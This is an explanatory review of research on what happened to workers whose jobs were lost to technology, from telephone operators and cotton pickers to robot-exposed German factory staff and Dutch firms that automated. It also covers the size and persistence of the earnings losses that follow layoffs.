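Young women who came of age after a city switched to dial telephones seem to have been as likely to have a job as those before them. The switch cut the share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 working as operators by about 0.7 percentage points. A loss that small would be hard to detect in their overall employment, and the data only just rule it out. Feigenbaum and Gross found that, among young women with work, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 and the share who were typists, stenographers or secretaries rose by 0.5.

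For women in their early twenties, job growth was mostly in secretarial work, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard. For those under 21, it was mostly in restaurants, which paid less. Typical occupational pay for this youngest group fell by about 2 percent, a far smaller loss than existing operators suffered.

Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations for why employment held up. They found no fall in wages that would have led employers to hire everyone, though their wage data are rough enough that they could have missed a change of up to 10 percent. The young women's share of the growing occupations did not rise, which suggests they were not taking jobs from other groups. Dial telephones saved businesses less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, so higher productivity is unlikely to have created the jobs. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after a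 switch, so cheaper service could not have left customers with more to spend elsewhere. The switch also did not coincide with the arrival of electricity or motor vehicles.

The remaining explanation is that employers may have found new uses for capable young women because they knew these workers were available. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor might have hired a stenographer to take patient notes, and "medical stenographer" did become a job title in this period. This explanation rests partly on ruling out the others, and it is weaker for restaurant work, where the researchers found no similar spread into new industries.

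Office work was also growing. The white-collar share of women's non-farm jobs rose from about 20 percent in 1900 to nearly 50 percent in 1950. But young women's employment fell after the switch to dial telephones in the cities that the early Depression hit hardest, where demand was weak. It also did worse in manufacturing cities, whose employers mostly hired men.

### Five plants in the early 1960s

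The Bureau of Labor Statistics case studies of 1964 give a much fuller record of factory workers. They cover close to 3,000 people who lost their jobs between July 1960 and June 1962, with new technology as one of several causes. The figures below come from the studies' tables on employment, new industries and pay. The last four columns are percentages of those who were working again.

| Plant | Months from layoff to survey | Working | Unemployed | Not looking | In the same industry | Self-employed | Paid less per hour | Paid at least 20% less |
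|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery | 6 to 19 | 83% | 8% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 79% | 32% |
| Automotive equipment | 10 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 47% | 2% | 58% | 29% |
| Glass jars | 8 | 50% | 39% | 11% | 21% | 5% | 74% | 54% |
| Floor covering | 16 | 74% | 17% | 9% | 17% | 2% | 54% | 24% |
| Two iron foundries | 13 and 21 | 59% | 28% | 13% | 8% | 3% | 76% | 38% |

When the Bureau surveyed the workers, about two-thirds had jobs, nearly a quarter were unemployed, and a tenth had stopped looking. Unemployment in the surrounding areas was only 3 to 5 percent at the time. The length of time since the layoffs does not alone explain the differences between plants, since over a quarter of the foundry workers were still unemployed after 13 months or more.

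Most people who found work left their industry. The steel mills that dominated the area employed 31 percent of the refinery's former workers who had jobs. Others joined the police, the fire service or the post office. Former glass workers found work on construction sites and in hospitals, restaurants, a state college and the public schools. The foundry workers went into construction, shops, schools and other factories. In each of the five groups, only 2 to 6 percent of those working were self-employed, and some of them would probably have been self-employed anyway.

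The exceptions were people who moved with their old employer. The automotive equipment company transferred about 800 jobs to a plant 150 miles away, and its union contract let workers follow their jobs and keep their seniority, which protected them from future layoffs. About 30 percent of those eligible went. Without these transfers, 21 percent of re-employed workers would have stayed in the same industry, instead of 47 percent. The floor covering company also offered jobs at a plant 70 miles away, but workers who took them went to the bottom of the seniority list, and no more than one in eight accepted.

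Many of those who moved kept their old homes and drove back at weekends, because they feared the new plant would close too or had a spouse with a job in the old town. Workers in their late fifties were more likely to transfer than others, apparently because they did not expect another employer to hire them and could not afford to lose their pensions.

In every group, more than half of the people who found new jobs earned less per hour than before, and at least about a quarter had lost 20 percent or more. Some of the cuts came from moving to less skilled work. Maintenance workers and skilled tradesmen such as toolmakers often found the same kind of job elsewhere, but machine operators rarely did. At every plant, fewer than a third of the operators found another job as an operator, and a good many became labourers or cleaners, including most of the re-employed operators from the foundries.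 Workers usually had to start again from nothing on pensions, holidays and protection from layoffs, which all depended on length of service.

Women fared far worse than men. At the two plants with enough women to compare, about a quarter of the women had jobs, compared with two-thirds of the men. At the glass plant, most of the former jar packers were women, and 71 percent of the packers were unemployed. Nearly half of the packers who had found work were in domestic service or restaurants. Unemployment was highest at ages 45 to 54 among women and 55 to 59 among men.

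Workers complained about age discrimination more than anything else. A 50-year-old foundry worker described himself as "too old to work and too young for a pension". Many workers over 60 gave up looking for jobs. Some of them retired, though often earlier than they had planned and on a smaller pension. The automotive company paid pensions to 375 people after announcing the closure, which drained the fund so badly that workers under 50 lost all their pension rights. Families also adjusted, as the weavers' households had done, and the share of wives with jobs rose after every layoff, mostly through part-time work.

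The refinery comes closest to a case of technological displacement. In 1959 it opened a single crude oil unit that did the work of ten smaller ones with 11 percent as many workers. About 1,800 jobs disappeared between 1958 and 1961, more than half of them without a layoff, because the company stopped hiring in 1957 and did not replace people who left. Nobody surveyed the people who would otherwise have been hired.

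The 800 people who lost their jobs at the refinery did better at finding work than those at any other plant, probably because they were younger and better educated. Their success may not mean that losing a job to a machine is less harmful than losing it to a closure. The refinery laid off the workers with the least seniority and persuaded some older workers to leave with a cash payment, so most of those looking for a job were under 45 and had finished high school. At the automotive equipment plant, which shut completely, almost everyone was over 45 and most had not finished high school. The refinery's workers found jobs quickly, but often at lower pay. Many had earned more than $3 an hour at the refinery, and 58 percent of the re-employed men in the top pay group had taken a cut of at least 20 percent.

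New technology eliminated jobs at the two foundries that had not adopted it. The company had installed a new process for steel castings at its other plants, and it closed these foundries because customers preferred the new product. One worker who had found another job told the Bureau that he and 17 others were about to lose their jobs there "because of automation".

Workers fared similarly after a layoff with no proven link to machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Weathering Layoffs in a Small Community* (1966) includes a study of 794 workers who lost their jobs at a carpet mill in a small north-eastern city between 1960 and 1962. The study's sponsors wanted to know about competition from imports, but found no conclusive evidence that it was the main cause. Interviewers spoke to 160 of the workers in April 1963. One in 12 had stopped looking for work, and a quarter of the rest were unemployed.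 Of those with jobs, nearly all had changed occupation, all had changed industry, and two-thirds earned less than at the mill.

People earned on average only 7 percent less in these later jobs than they had at the mill, but the workers had been unemployed for 45 percent of their time in the labour force since the layoff. Averaged over the whole period, including time without work, the weekly wages of those who had found work were at most 75 percent of their level in their last year at the mill. One in eight had not worked at all since the layoff.

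Over 98 percent of the carpet workers still lived in the area, although there was no other carpet mill within 150 miles and local unemployment was above 10 percent. More than three-quarters said they would not take a job beyond commuting distance. Most were middle-aged or older, many owned their homes, and many had a spouse who worked nearby. Their age and the local economy seem to have mattered more than the cause of the layoffs. This gives some support for using general layoffs as a guide to technological ones, at least in factories.

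### Cotton tenants and pickers

Farming lost far more workers in these decades than telephone exchanges or factories, and many of those who left farming moved to another region. In the cotton-growing South, a large share of farm workers were sharecroppers, who farmed a plot of someone else's land in return for part of the crop. Others picked cotton for a daily wage. Cotton needed many workers twice a year, for weeding in early summer and picking in autumn. Landowners kept families on the land all year partly so they would be there at harvest.

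Tractors began to break up sharecropping before anyone had a practical machine for picking cotton. An owner with a tractor could prepare the land in spring without tenants and their mules. He still needed pickers for a few weeks in autumn, but he could keep fewer families and hire people from nearby towns by the day. From 1933 the federal government also paid landowners to plant less cotton, and many responded by getting rid of tenants. Agricultural censuses counted about 776,000 sharecroppers in the South in 1930, 541,000 in 1940, 347,000 in 1950 and 121,000 in 1959.

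The mechanical picker came late in the decline of sharecropping. In October 1944 International Harvester's machines picked cotton before a crowd at the Hopson plantation in Mississippi, each picking about as much in an hour as 50 people could by hand. But machines harvested less than a tenth of the American crop in 1950, about half in 1960 and nearly all of it by 1970. Almost two-thirds of the fall in the number of sharecroppers between 1930 and 1959 had happened by 1950. The picker ended a system that tractors, farm policy and the war had already badly weakened.

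Many of the people who left the land went to cities. Between four and five million Black southerners moved to the North and West from 1940 to 1970, and white southerners left in even larger numbers. Men found work in car plants, steel mills and meatpacking houses, and women often worked in domestic service. Others moved only to the nearest southern town and rode trucks back to the fields when there was cotton to weed or pick. The migration totals do not separate people who lost farm work to a machine from other migrants, many of whom had never picked cotton for a living.

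Wages help show whether machines pushed cotton pickers out or city jobs drew them away. If machines had pushed them out, growers would have needed fewer pickers, and the rate for picking should have fallen. If better jobs had drawn them away, growers would have had to pay more to keep them. Picking rates rose steeply in the 1940s, when war factories were hiring and almost no machines were in the fields. In a 1986 article in the *Journal of Economic History*, the economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev estimated the two effects together and attributed nearly 80 percent of the decline in hand picking to higher wages elsewhere. On this account, growers bought machines largely because their pickers were leaving.

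Even an accurate estimate for the whole period can describe some people's experience badly. A young man who left Mississippi for Chicago in 1943 was mostly responding to better pay, while a woman of 55 still weeding cotton by the day in the Mississippi Delta in 1967 was at risk of losing her work. That year, large farms came under the federal minimum wage for the first time, at a special lower rate of a dollar an hour. Planters who had been paying about three dollars a day turned to chemical weedkillers, and machines already did most of the picking. Many of the workers who lost their seasonal jobs were too old, or had too little schooling, for the city jobs that had drawn their neighbours away.

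## Where did workers go when computers and robots took over routine jobs?

In the 1950s American companies began to use computers for office work that follows fixed rules, and manufacturers later used robots for the same kind of work on the assembly line. Economists call this work routine because its rules are explicit enough for a machine or program to follow. Automating it did not always reduce the number of workers. Barcode scanners cut the time grocery cashiers spent on checkout by 18 to 19 percent, as Bessen and colleagues point out, but the number of cashiers grew. The number of bank tellers also grew after banks installed cash machines. Because the machines usually took over only part of a job, displaced routine workers are harder to identify than the telephone operators were.

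### Fewer newcomers to American routine jobs

Clerks, typists and machine operators mostly earned middling wages, and their share of American jobs has shrunk since about 1980. A group of occupations can shrink even if workers leave at the same rate as before, because employers can hire fewer replacements. Suppose that 10 percent of the 1,000 workers in a hypothetical occupation leave each year, and employers hire 100 people to replace them. If employers start hiring only 80 a year and the leaving rate stays the same, the occupation will have about 870 workers after ten years.

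In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) followed people from month to month in the U.S. household survey that also supplies the official displaced worker figures. Changes in how often young people moved into and out of routine jobs mattered most to the decline in those jobs. In a shorter article the same year, *The who and how of disappearing routine jobs*, they explain that fewer people were entering these jobs, while the rate of leaving had not risen. Routine office workers, who tended to be educated women, often moved to better occupations.

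Other people ended up worse off. *Disappearing routine jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, 2017) found that a few demographic groups account for most of the decline in routine jobs over 35 years, chiefly men with little education and women with a moderate amount. These groups also account for a substantial share of the growth in low-paid manual and service work, such as cleaning and serving food, and in the number of people without jobs. The study compares, for example, 30-year-old men without a high school diploma in 1980 with similar men in 2010. These are different people, so the results are better evidence about later cohorts than about anyone who lost a job. Automation may also be only part of the cause. In the paper's model, better automation technology could not by itself reproduce both the shift between occupations and the fall in employment.

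In a 2016 article, Cortes followed the same American workers over time. Routine workers who earned the most, given their schooling and experience, tended to move into professional and managerial jobs, while those who earned the least tended to move into low-paid services. Over the long run, workers who left routine jobs had faster wage growth than those who stayed. Some of those who left had presumably been laid off and others had left for better jobs, but the article does not separate the two groups.

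### German factory workers who changed jobs without changing employer

The effects of industrial robots are easier to isolate than those of office computers, because robots do specific physical tasks, such as welding and painting, and suppliers report how many they sell to each industry. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) uses these counts to compare 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. The car industry installed more than 100 additional robots per thousand workers, so car-making towns were far more exposed than others.

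Each additional robot meant about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs in the area and about 2 more jobs outside manufacturing, leaving total employment roughly unchanged. Most of the new jobs were in services that firms buy from other firms, such as cleaning, security and computing.

Dauth and colleagues then broke down the lost manufacturing jobs by where the missing workers would have come from. The table gives their estimates per 100 jobs lost.

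| Manufacturing workers in 2014, by their situation in 1994 | Change for every 100 manufacturing jobs lost |
|---|---|
| In local manufacturing, and still at the same plant | 37 more |
| In local manufacturing, but now at a different plant | 54 fewer |
| Not yet in the labour market | 53 fewer |
| Without a job | 19 fewer |
| Working in another local sector | 11 fewer |
| Working in another region | 1 fewer |

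Established factory workers bore a net 17 of the 100 losses, and people who had not started work in 1994 bore 53. The robots actually made it more likely that a worker would still be at the same plant twenty years later. Three-quarters of this effect came from people doing a different occupation there, usually one that paid more and involved less routine work. (The estimates are uncertain. By the stricter of the two tests that Dauth and colleagues apply, the total loss of manufacturing jobs could be due to chance, though the increase in people staying at their plant probably is not.)

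Workers who had to leave did much worse. Fewer of them found jobs at other factories, because those factories were installing robots too. They were also no more likely to move into local services, where the new jobs went mostly to young people starting work and to people from other regions. On average, robots hardly changed the earnings of people already in manufacturing, but this average combines gains for those whose plants kept them with large losses for those who had to leave.

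Some plants may have kept their workers because firing them was expensive. In regions where union membership was above the median, robots raised the chance of staying at the same plant by twice as much as elsewhere, and manufacturing lost about a third as many jobs. Dauth and colleagues caution that these regions may differ in other ways. In the United States, where unions are weaker, an earlier study with the same design found that robots reduced total employment and wages. German plants could also avoid layoffs by hiring fewer young people, as the American oil refinery had done in the late 1950s. Young Germans in regions exposed to robots became more likely to go to university and less likely to do an apprenticeship.

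### Dutch workers whose firms automated

The German results cover one kind of machine, used mostly in factories. Dutch data cover automation across almost the whole private sector, because firms in the Netherlands report what they pay outside specialists for automation services. This spending covers things like self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) linked these accounts for 2000 to 2016 to workers' earnings records.

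Firms tend to spend on automation in bursts. In their 2020 draft of the article, Bessen and colleagues measured a firm's automation spending each year as a share of its average other costs. They called a year a spike if that share was at least three times the firm's average for all other years. A firm that usually spends 1 percent would need to spend at least 3 percent. Of the 35,567 firms in the data, 10,422 had a spike, and most of these had only one. If a firm had several, the researchers counted the largest as its automation event.

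The workers studied had been at their firm for at least three years before it automated. The comparison group was similarly long-serving workers at firms that automated at least five years later (in 2008 or after, for a firm that automated in 2003). Both groups worked in the same sector and had earned similar amounts in the three previous years. Firms that never automated were a poor comparison because they were growing about 2 percent a year more slowly than firms that did.

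In the 2020 draft, the average worker lost 1 percent of a year's earnings in the year of the event, and the loss grew by half a point each year, to 3 percent in the fifth year. These losses add up to 10 percent, or about 4,000 euros. The total is 9 percent in the published article and 11 percent in *Automatic Reaction*, Bessen and colleagues' 2019 version. In both the 2020 draft and the published article, the loss came from days without work. Workers who had jobs earned about as much per day as the comparison group.

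This figure is an average over everyone who had been at the firm for three years, most of whom were still there. If one worker in ten had borne the entire loss, each of those workers would have lost 40,000 euros. Averaging could also hide pay cuts. If one worker in 20 took a new job at 10 percent less pay, the average daily wage would fall by only half a percent, too little for the data to detect reliably.

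The 2020 draft also reports where people were in the fifth year, counting the year of the event as the first. Its figures work out as follows for every 1,000 workers:

| Situation in the fifth year | Comparison workers | Workers whose firm automated |
|---|---|---|
| Left the firm that year (per 1,000 still there) | 88 | 125 |
| Self-employed | 52 | 55 |
| Retired early | 17 | 20 |

Automation pushed about 3 in every 1,000 people into self-employment and another 3 into early retirement. The increase in self-employment is too small to have replaced much of the lost income. Early retirement was rarer to begin with, so an increase of the same size raised it by nearly a fifth. These figures come from the draft with the 10 percent loss, so they may be slightly too high. The published article's main findings are close to the draft's, so the pattern is unlikely to have changed much.

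Time without work is more common than either of these outcomes. In the fifth year, workers at automating firms spent on average 4.5 more days without a job than the comparison group, equivalent to 12 more in every 1,000 being out of work all year. Over the five years, increased benefits replaced only about 15 percent of their lost earnings, or around 600 euros per worker, all of it from unemployment insurance.

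The published article finds larger losses among older workers, people with a mid-level education and employees of smaller firms. Perhaps a small firm has fewer other jobs than a German car plant to offer workers whose tasks have been automated. The evidence on education is mixed. *Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups*, a recent working paper, cites a 2023 study by Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that workers with little education lost out in the Netherlands.

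In the 2020 draft of the Dutch study, workers who had been at the firm for less than three years did not lose income. This is compatible with the German finding that young people bore most of the losses, because those losses were jobs that young people never got, which do not appear in Dutch records of existing staff. Some of the newer Dutch staff may also have been hired to work with the new technology.

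Bessen and colleagues did the same analysis for computers, using years in which a firm spent at least three times its usual amount on them. Established workers lost no income and were no more likely to leave. This does not prove that computers are harmless to office workers. The spending figures cover only hardware, so a firm that replaced its bookkeepers with a program running on its existing machines would not count. Many of the purchases were probably new computers for staff who kept doing the same job.

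### A career in a shrinking occupation

Workers can lose a trade gradually, without any single employer making a large investment. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) followed Swedes aged 25 to 36 in 1985 over the next 28 years, and compared those whose occupations later shrank with those whose occupations did not.

Researchers studying Swedish workers classed an occupation as shrinking if its American employment had fallen by at least a quarter since the mid-1980s, based on the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, an American career guide. The handbook's categories are finer than the Swedish ones. For example, it lists typists, whose numbers collapsed, separately from secretaries, whose numbers grew. The occupations that shrank in America generally shrank in Sweden too.

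Workers in shrinking occupations earned between 2 and 5 percent less over the 28 years. The 5 percent figure comes from comparing them with people of similar age, education, pay and location, and the 2 percent figure from comparing them with people who also had similar kinds of jobs. Edin and colleagues think both figures probably overstate the damage, because workers in other occupations are likely to have gained from the new technology. They found similar losses among only those occupations that technology had probably replaced, which again supports using evidence on declining jobs in general.

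Most Swedes would have changed occupation anyway. Only 29 percent of the whole sample were still in their 1985 occupation in 2013. Being in a shrinking occupation lowered that chance by 11 percentage points compared with similar people, and by 4.5 points when the comparison also accounted for the type of job. These figures include people who had stopped working. People generally did not move to another part of the country, although the lowest-paid were slightly more likely to do so. Annual earnings losses were greatest during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s, which may mean that many people could change jobs without much trouble while employers were hiring.

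The lowest-paid third of workers in each shrinking occupation lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings, far more than the average. Edin and colleagues use typists who become cashiers to explain why this is surprising. If changing jobs were easy, the best typists would lose the most, because few of them would also be outstanding cashiers, while bad typists would have little to lose. But the worst-paid typists may also be the people other employers are slowest to hire. Both the lowest and the highest earners were more likely than those in the middle to leave a shrinking occupation, though the result for the highest earners is less certain. This fits a pattern in which the lowest earners lost their jobs and the highest earners left by choice, much as Cortes found in the United States.

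Swedish workers also had unusual help because the government spent heavily on retraining and job placement. Starting out in a shrinking occupation raised the chance of ever entering a state retraining programme by 9 to 27 percent. In an earlier version of the study, Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in the United States, but the US estimates are much less precise.

### Early retirement and disability benefits

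The unemployment rate leaves out people who are not looking for work, so it falls when a displaced worker gives up looking. Suppose 940 people in a town have jobs and 60 are looking for one, which makes the unemployment rate 6 percent (60 out of 1,000). If 30 of the unemployed retire or start to draw disability benefits, the rate falls to 3.1 percent (30 out of 970), although the town has no more jobs than before.

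Older workers often leave by retiring early. Swedes who were aged 37 to 48 in 1985 and in an occupation that later shrank lost between four and eight months of work over the rest of their careers, and earlier retirement accounts for about half of that loss. The German figures are less informative about retirement because they do not show why people disappeared from the employment records, which also exclude civil servants and the self-employed.

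Disability benefits are a much less visible destination. Claimants have to show that a health problem limits their ability to work, and applying makes most sense for people with poor health and few job prospects. Job loss can therefore increase the number of genuine claims. A 58-year-old machine operator with a bad back may manage well in a familiar job, then lose it and find that no other employer will hire someone who can't lift things.

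The best-known estimate is from the United States and covers all layoffs, not only those caused by technology. In a 2003 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the economists David Autor and Mark Duggan studied federal disability insurance. The share of adults below retirement age who received it had grown by 60 percent between 1984 and 2001. Autor and Duggan attributed the growth to looser screening, a fall in demand for less skilled workers, and benefits that replaced more of a low earner's wage. They estimated that these changes together doubled the chance that a displaced worker who had not finished high school would leave the labour force, and lowered the national unemployment rate by half a percentage point.

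Dutch firms that automated did not send more people onto disability benefits. Disability payments to their established workers fell slightly, which Bessen and colleagues attribute to workers losing partial disability benefits when they changed employer. Dutch employers had used the disability scheme to shed staff in the 1980s, but the government had tightened the rules by the time most of these firms automated. Whether a displaced worker ends up on disability benefits, in early retirement or on unemployment insurance seems to depend heavily on which is easiest to get.

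The lowest-paid third of Swedes in shrinking occupations lost at least 1.2 years of work over the period. Unemployment and state retraining account for only 22 percent of that time. Edin and colleagues suggest that these workers may have spent the rest looking for a job without receiving benefits, in training they paid for themselves, or out of the labour force, but they had no data to show which.

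## How much did displaced workers lose, and why did the losses last?

Most displaced workers eventually found another job, so much of their loss was in pay. Long-run records of layoffs in general provide a baseline for judging whether workers lose more when technology eliminates their jobs than when, say, their employer goes bankrupt.

### The usual shape of the loss

The Pennsylvania workers whom Jacobson and colleagues followed had been with their employers for at least six years. Their earnings began to slip about three years before the layoff. By their last full quarter in the job they were earning about $1,000 less than expected, a shortfall of roughly a sixth of normal pay. In the short run the layoff cost them more than half their earnings, according to the summary in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011). Earnings partly recovered over the next three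 years and then stopped catching up. Six years after the layoff these workers were still earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss of 25 percent.

The early dip in earnings seems to have come partly from temporary layoffs, since the displaced workers drew more unemployment benefit than others in their last two years. Their earnings were also falling behind those of colleagues at the same firm, so some workers were evidently more likely to lose their jobs well before the firm made large cuts. The long-term loss is about $1,200 a quarter compared with colleagues who kept their jobs, whose pay also suffered.

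To check whether the losses arose because firms had laid off their weaker workers, Jacobson and colleagues allowed for each worker's earnings to grow at a different rate, and the estimated loss became larger. People who left healthier firms, many of whom had probably quit, lost half as much at first and recovered within three to five years.

Pennsylvania also had a very weak job market in the early 1980s. Unemployment averaged 13.5 percent in Pittsburgh in 1982 and 1983, against 8.5 percent in Philadelphia, and displaced workers around Pittsburgh lost $700 more per quarter in the long run than those around Philadelphia. But Jacobson and colleagues estimated that the average long-term loss would have been only 30 percent smaller if the whole state had done as well as Philadelphia.

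### What a recession adds

Davis and von Wachter used national Social Security earnings records to compare men who lost their jobs in expansions with men who lost them in recessions. The men were 50 or younger, had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees, and left during a mass layoff. Their earnings losses in the first year were 25 percent if they lost their jobs in an expansion and 39 percent if they lost them in a recession. Ten to twenty years later, the losses were still about 10 percent for the first group and 15 to 20 percent for the second.

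Davis and von Wachter added up losses over twenty years, discounting later ones at 5 percent a year, so $1,000 lost ten years from now counts as about $614 today. They then expressed the total in years of the worker's old pay. The last column below applies their figures to someone who earned $50,000.

| Unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss over 20 years, in years of old pay | Loss on a $50,000 salary |
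|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | $53,000 |
| 5.0 to 5.9% | 1.56 | $78,000 |
| 6.0 to 6.9% | 1.58 | $79,000 |
| 7.0 to 7.9% | 2.07 | $103,500 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $141,000 |

The American unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so a layoff that month would belong in the first row. This is only a rough guide because the estimates come from men who lost their jobs between 1980 and 2005. The estimates may also be too high, partly because the records show no earnings for men who started businesses. Davis and von Wachter compared displaced men with men who stayed at their firms in the year of the layoff and the next two years. Adding other leavers to the comparison reduces the estimated loss by about a quarter, though they think the higher figure is more accurate. Krolikowski's method, which allows for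 the ordinary risk of losing a job, gives an even smaller loss.

Job loss was followed by higher death rates as well as lower pay. Among mature men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, death rates at first rose by up to 100 percent. If their death rates stayed higher for life, they would live 1 to 1.5 years less. Davis and von Wachter consider this a very bad case because the recession there was so deep. Studies in Sweden and Norway also found higher death rates after job loss, even though both countries have public health insurance.

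### Does it cost more to lose a job to technology?

In an April 2026 research note, Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels studied displaced workers' losses using long-running government surveys of more than 20,000 Americans, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations where technology caused the steepest falls in employment, and counted workers who lost jobs in those occupations as displaced by technology.

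This method sorts people by occupation and doesn't establish why any one of them was laid off. A typist whose employer went bankrupt counts as displaced by technology, but a worker replaced by a machine in a growing occupation does not. The results therefore describe what happened to people who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* that these workers took about a month longer to find a new job than people displaced from steadier occupations, and that when they did, their pay after inflation fell by over 3 percent more. Over the next ten years, their inflation-adjusted earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. For someone who started on $50,000, the gap with people who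 were never displaced is close to $5,000 a year by the end of the decade, and they would probably have lost half of that after any layoff.

The 5-point gap is the better measure of what technology adds to a displaced worker's losses, because it excludes people who never lose a job, whom Krolikowski considers unusually lucky. In the bank's data, an ordinary layoff reduced earnings growth over ten years by about 5 points, far less than the 25 percent loss in Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania workers had all held their jobs for years and lost them in or near a severe recession, whereas the surveys presumably include many people who had only recently started the jobs they lost.

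A later Goldman note, from October 2026, lists the 25 occupations in which technology cut the demand for labour most, including photo processors, proofreaders, file clerks, typists and telephone operators. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25 percent in the five years after the new technology arrived, according to Zhao (2026) in *25% of Jobs Gone in Five Years*, a Chinese-language article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The list may not match the one behind the April results. It also includes cashiers and bank tellers, whose numbers grew for years after scanners and cash machines arrived, so the results depend heavily on the period an economist chooses.

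In 19 of those occupations, people began leaving at a higher rate, by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. Hiring rates fell in only 13, and by much less. Cortes and colleagues, by contrast, found that American routine jobs shrank mainly because fewer people entered them. The results probably differ because the bank picked extreme cases. A typical routine occupation declined slowly enough for employers to rely on hiring fewer people, but photo processing lost nearly 60 percent of its jobs in five years.

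Joseph Briggs, another Goldman economist, found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). This timing makes matters worse for the workers. In the April note, a recession added about three weeks to the extra time that technology-displaced workers needed to find a job, and about 5 points each to their extra risk of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labour force.

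### Why pay stayed low

Time without work explains the initial drop in earnings much better than the lasting loss, since an extra month of unemployment costs a worker a twelfth of one year's pay only once. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found that workers in Washington State who lost their jobs during the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 had lower earnings mainly because their hourly wages dropped and were slow to recover. By contrast, the Dutch automation study found that almost all of the loss came from days without work, but it averaged over whole workforces, most of whom had kept their jobs.

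Repeated unemployment can still do lasting harm. Davis and von Wachter report that displaced workers had less stable jobs and more volatile earnings for up to ten years. Those who quickly found a stable job in their old industry earned significantly more than other displaced workers.

Some firms pay more than others would for the same person, so workers who lose jobs at those firms will probably end up at firms that pay less. Lachowska and colleagues, whose records linked workers to employers, found that this explained only 17 percent of the losses.

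The Pennsylvania results suggest that something else about the old job mattered. Former manufacturing workers who found jobs in the same narrow industry were still earning 20 percent less than expected six years later. Those who moved to a different manufacturing industry lost 18 percent, so experience in the old industry gave no visible protection. Those who left manufacturing lost 38 percent. Jacobson and colleagues could not identify what the workers had lost. Union wages alone would not explain it, because the losses also appeared in finance and services. Seniority pay would not explain it either, because workers starting again at the bottom should then have had faster raises than before, and they did not.

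One possibility is that their skills had gone out of date while they were still employed. Employers may keep paying an experienced worker who does the job the old way, but they advertise for someone who can do it the new way. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, tested this with nearly all the job advertisements posted online in the United States. For each occupation, they calculated how much the share of advertisements asking for computer or software skills rose between 2007 and 2017, and compared this with the change in pay of people who had lost jobs in that occupation. Workers from the occupations where requirements had risen fastest lost the most. These larger losses came from people who switched to another occupation. Braxton and Taska attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change.

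Their paper includes a simple model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that one kind of job pays $50,000 and a simpler kind pays $35,000. New software then appears, and employers fill vacancies for the better job only with people who can use it, at $55,000. Existing staff stay at $50,000. If 100 of them are laid off and 40 cannot use the software, the other 60 find work at $55,000 and the 40 have to take the simpler job. The group's average pay falls to $47,000, although most of them earn more than before. With these numbers, the average falls whenever more than a quarter of those laid off lack the new skill.

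The 45 percent figure concerns how much technology added to workers' losses after a layoff, and it does not imply that technology caused any of the layoffs. The *Online Appendix* to Braxton and Taska's paper (2022) shows that occupations with rising software requirements were, on average, neither shrinking nor growing, and that pay in them rose faster than elsewhere. Architects saw the largest increase in software requirements. An architect who lost a job in the housing slump, and then found that every firm wanted design software, fits the pattern although no machine had taken the job. The size of the effect could be quite different for a file clerk whose whole occupation is vanishing.

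Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, separated labour-saving from labour-augmenting patents by comparing the text of major patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. They treated a patent as labour-saving if it resembled the occupation's routine tasks and as labour-augmenting if it resembled the others. They then followed individual workers, including those who changed jobs, in Social Security records from 1978 to 2016.

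Kogan and colleagues found that labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of exposed workers in both offices and factories. More than half of the average loss came from a greater chance of changing employer and taking a large earnings cut at the same time, which usually means a layoff. Labour-augmenting technology raised employment and the total wage bill, and new entrants earned more. But people already in the occupation lost a little on average, and older, better-paid office workers lost the most, so some of their high pay had probably been for knowing the old methods. Workers in the same industry whose own tasks were unaffected gained from both kinds of technology.

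Displaced workers whose skills lose value often end up in lower-paid occupations. Mei and Rindels found that technology-displaced workers tended to move into more routine jobs with less analytical work and less contact with people. Workers who switch occupations lose more than those who don't, but some of that difference reflects who had to switch rather than the effect of switching. As the economist Sarah Bana points out, switching is partly a choice, and people with good offers in their old line of work have little reason to leave it.

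### Who recovered

In the Goldman data, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as other technology-displaced workers. They changed occupation more readily and more often moved up to analytical work. Workers who had spent less time in the lost job also did better, which Mei attributed to their skills being easier to use elsewhere (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

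In official American figures covering layoffs of every kind, older workers were much less likely to be working again after losing a job. Among long-tenured workers who lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025, 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were working in January 2026. The share was 57.3 percent at ages 55 to 64 and 38.6 percent at 65 and over, though some of the oldest had no doubt chosen to retire. Even with unemployment fairly low, only about 49 percent of those who had lost full-time jobs and found new ones earned as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the previous survey.

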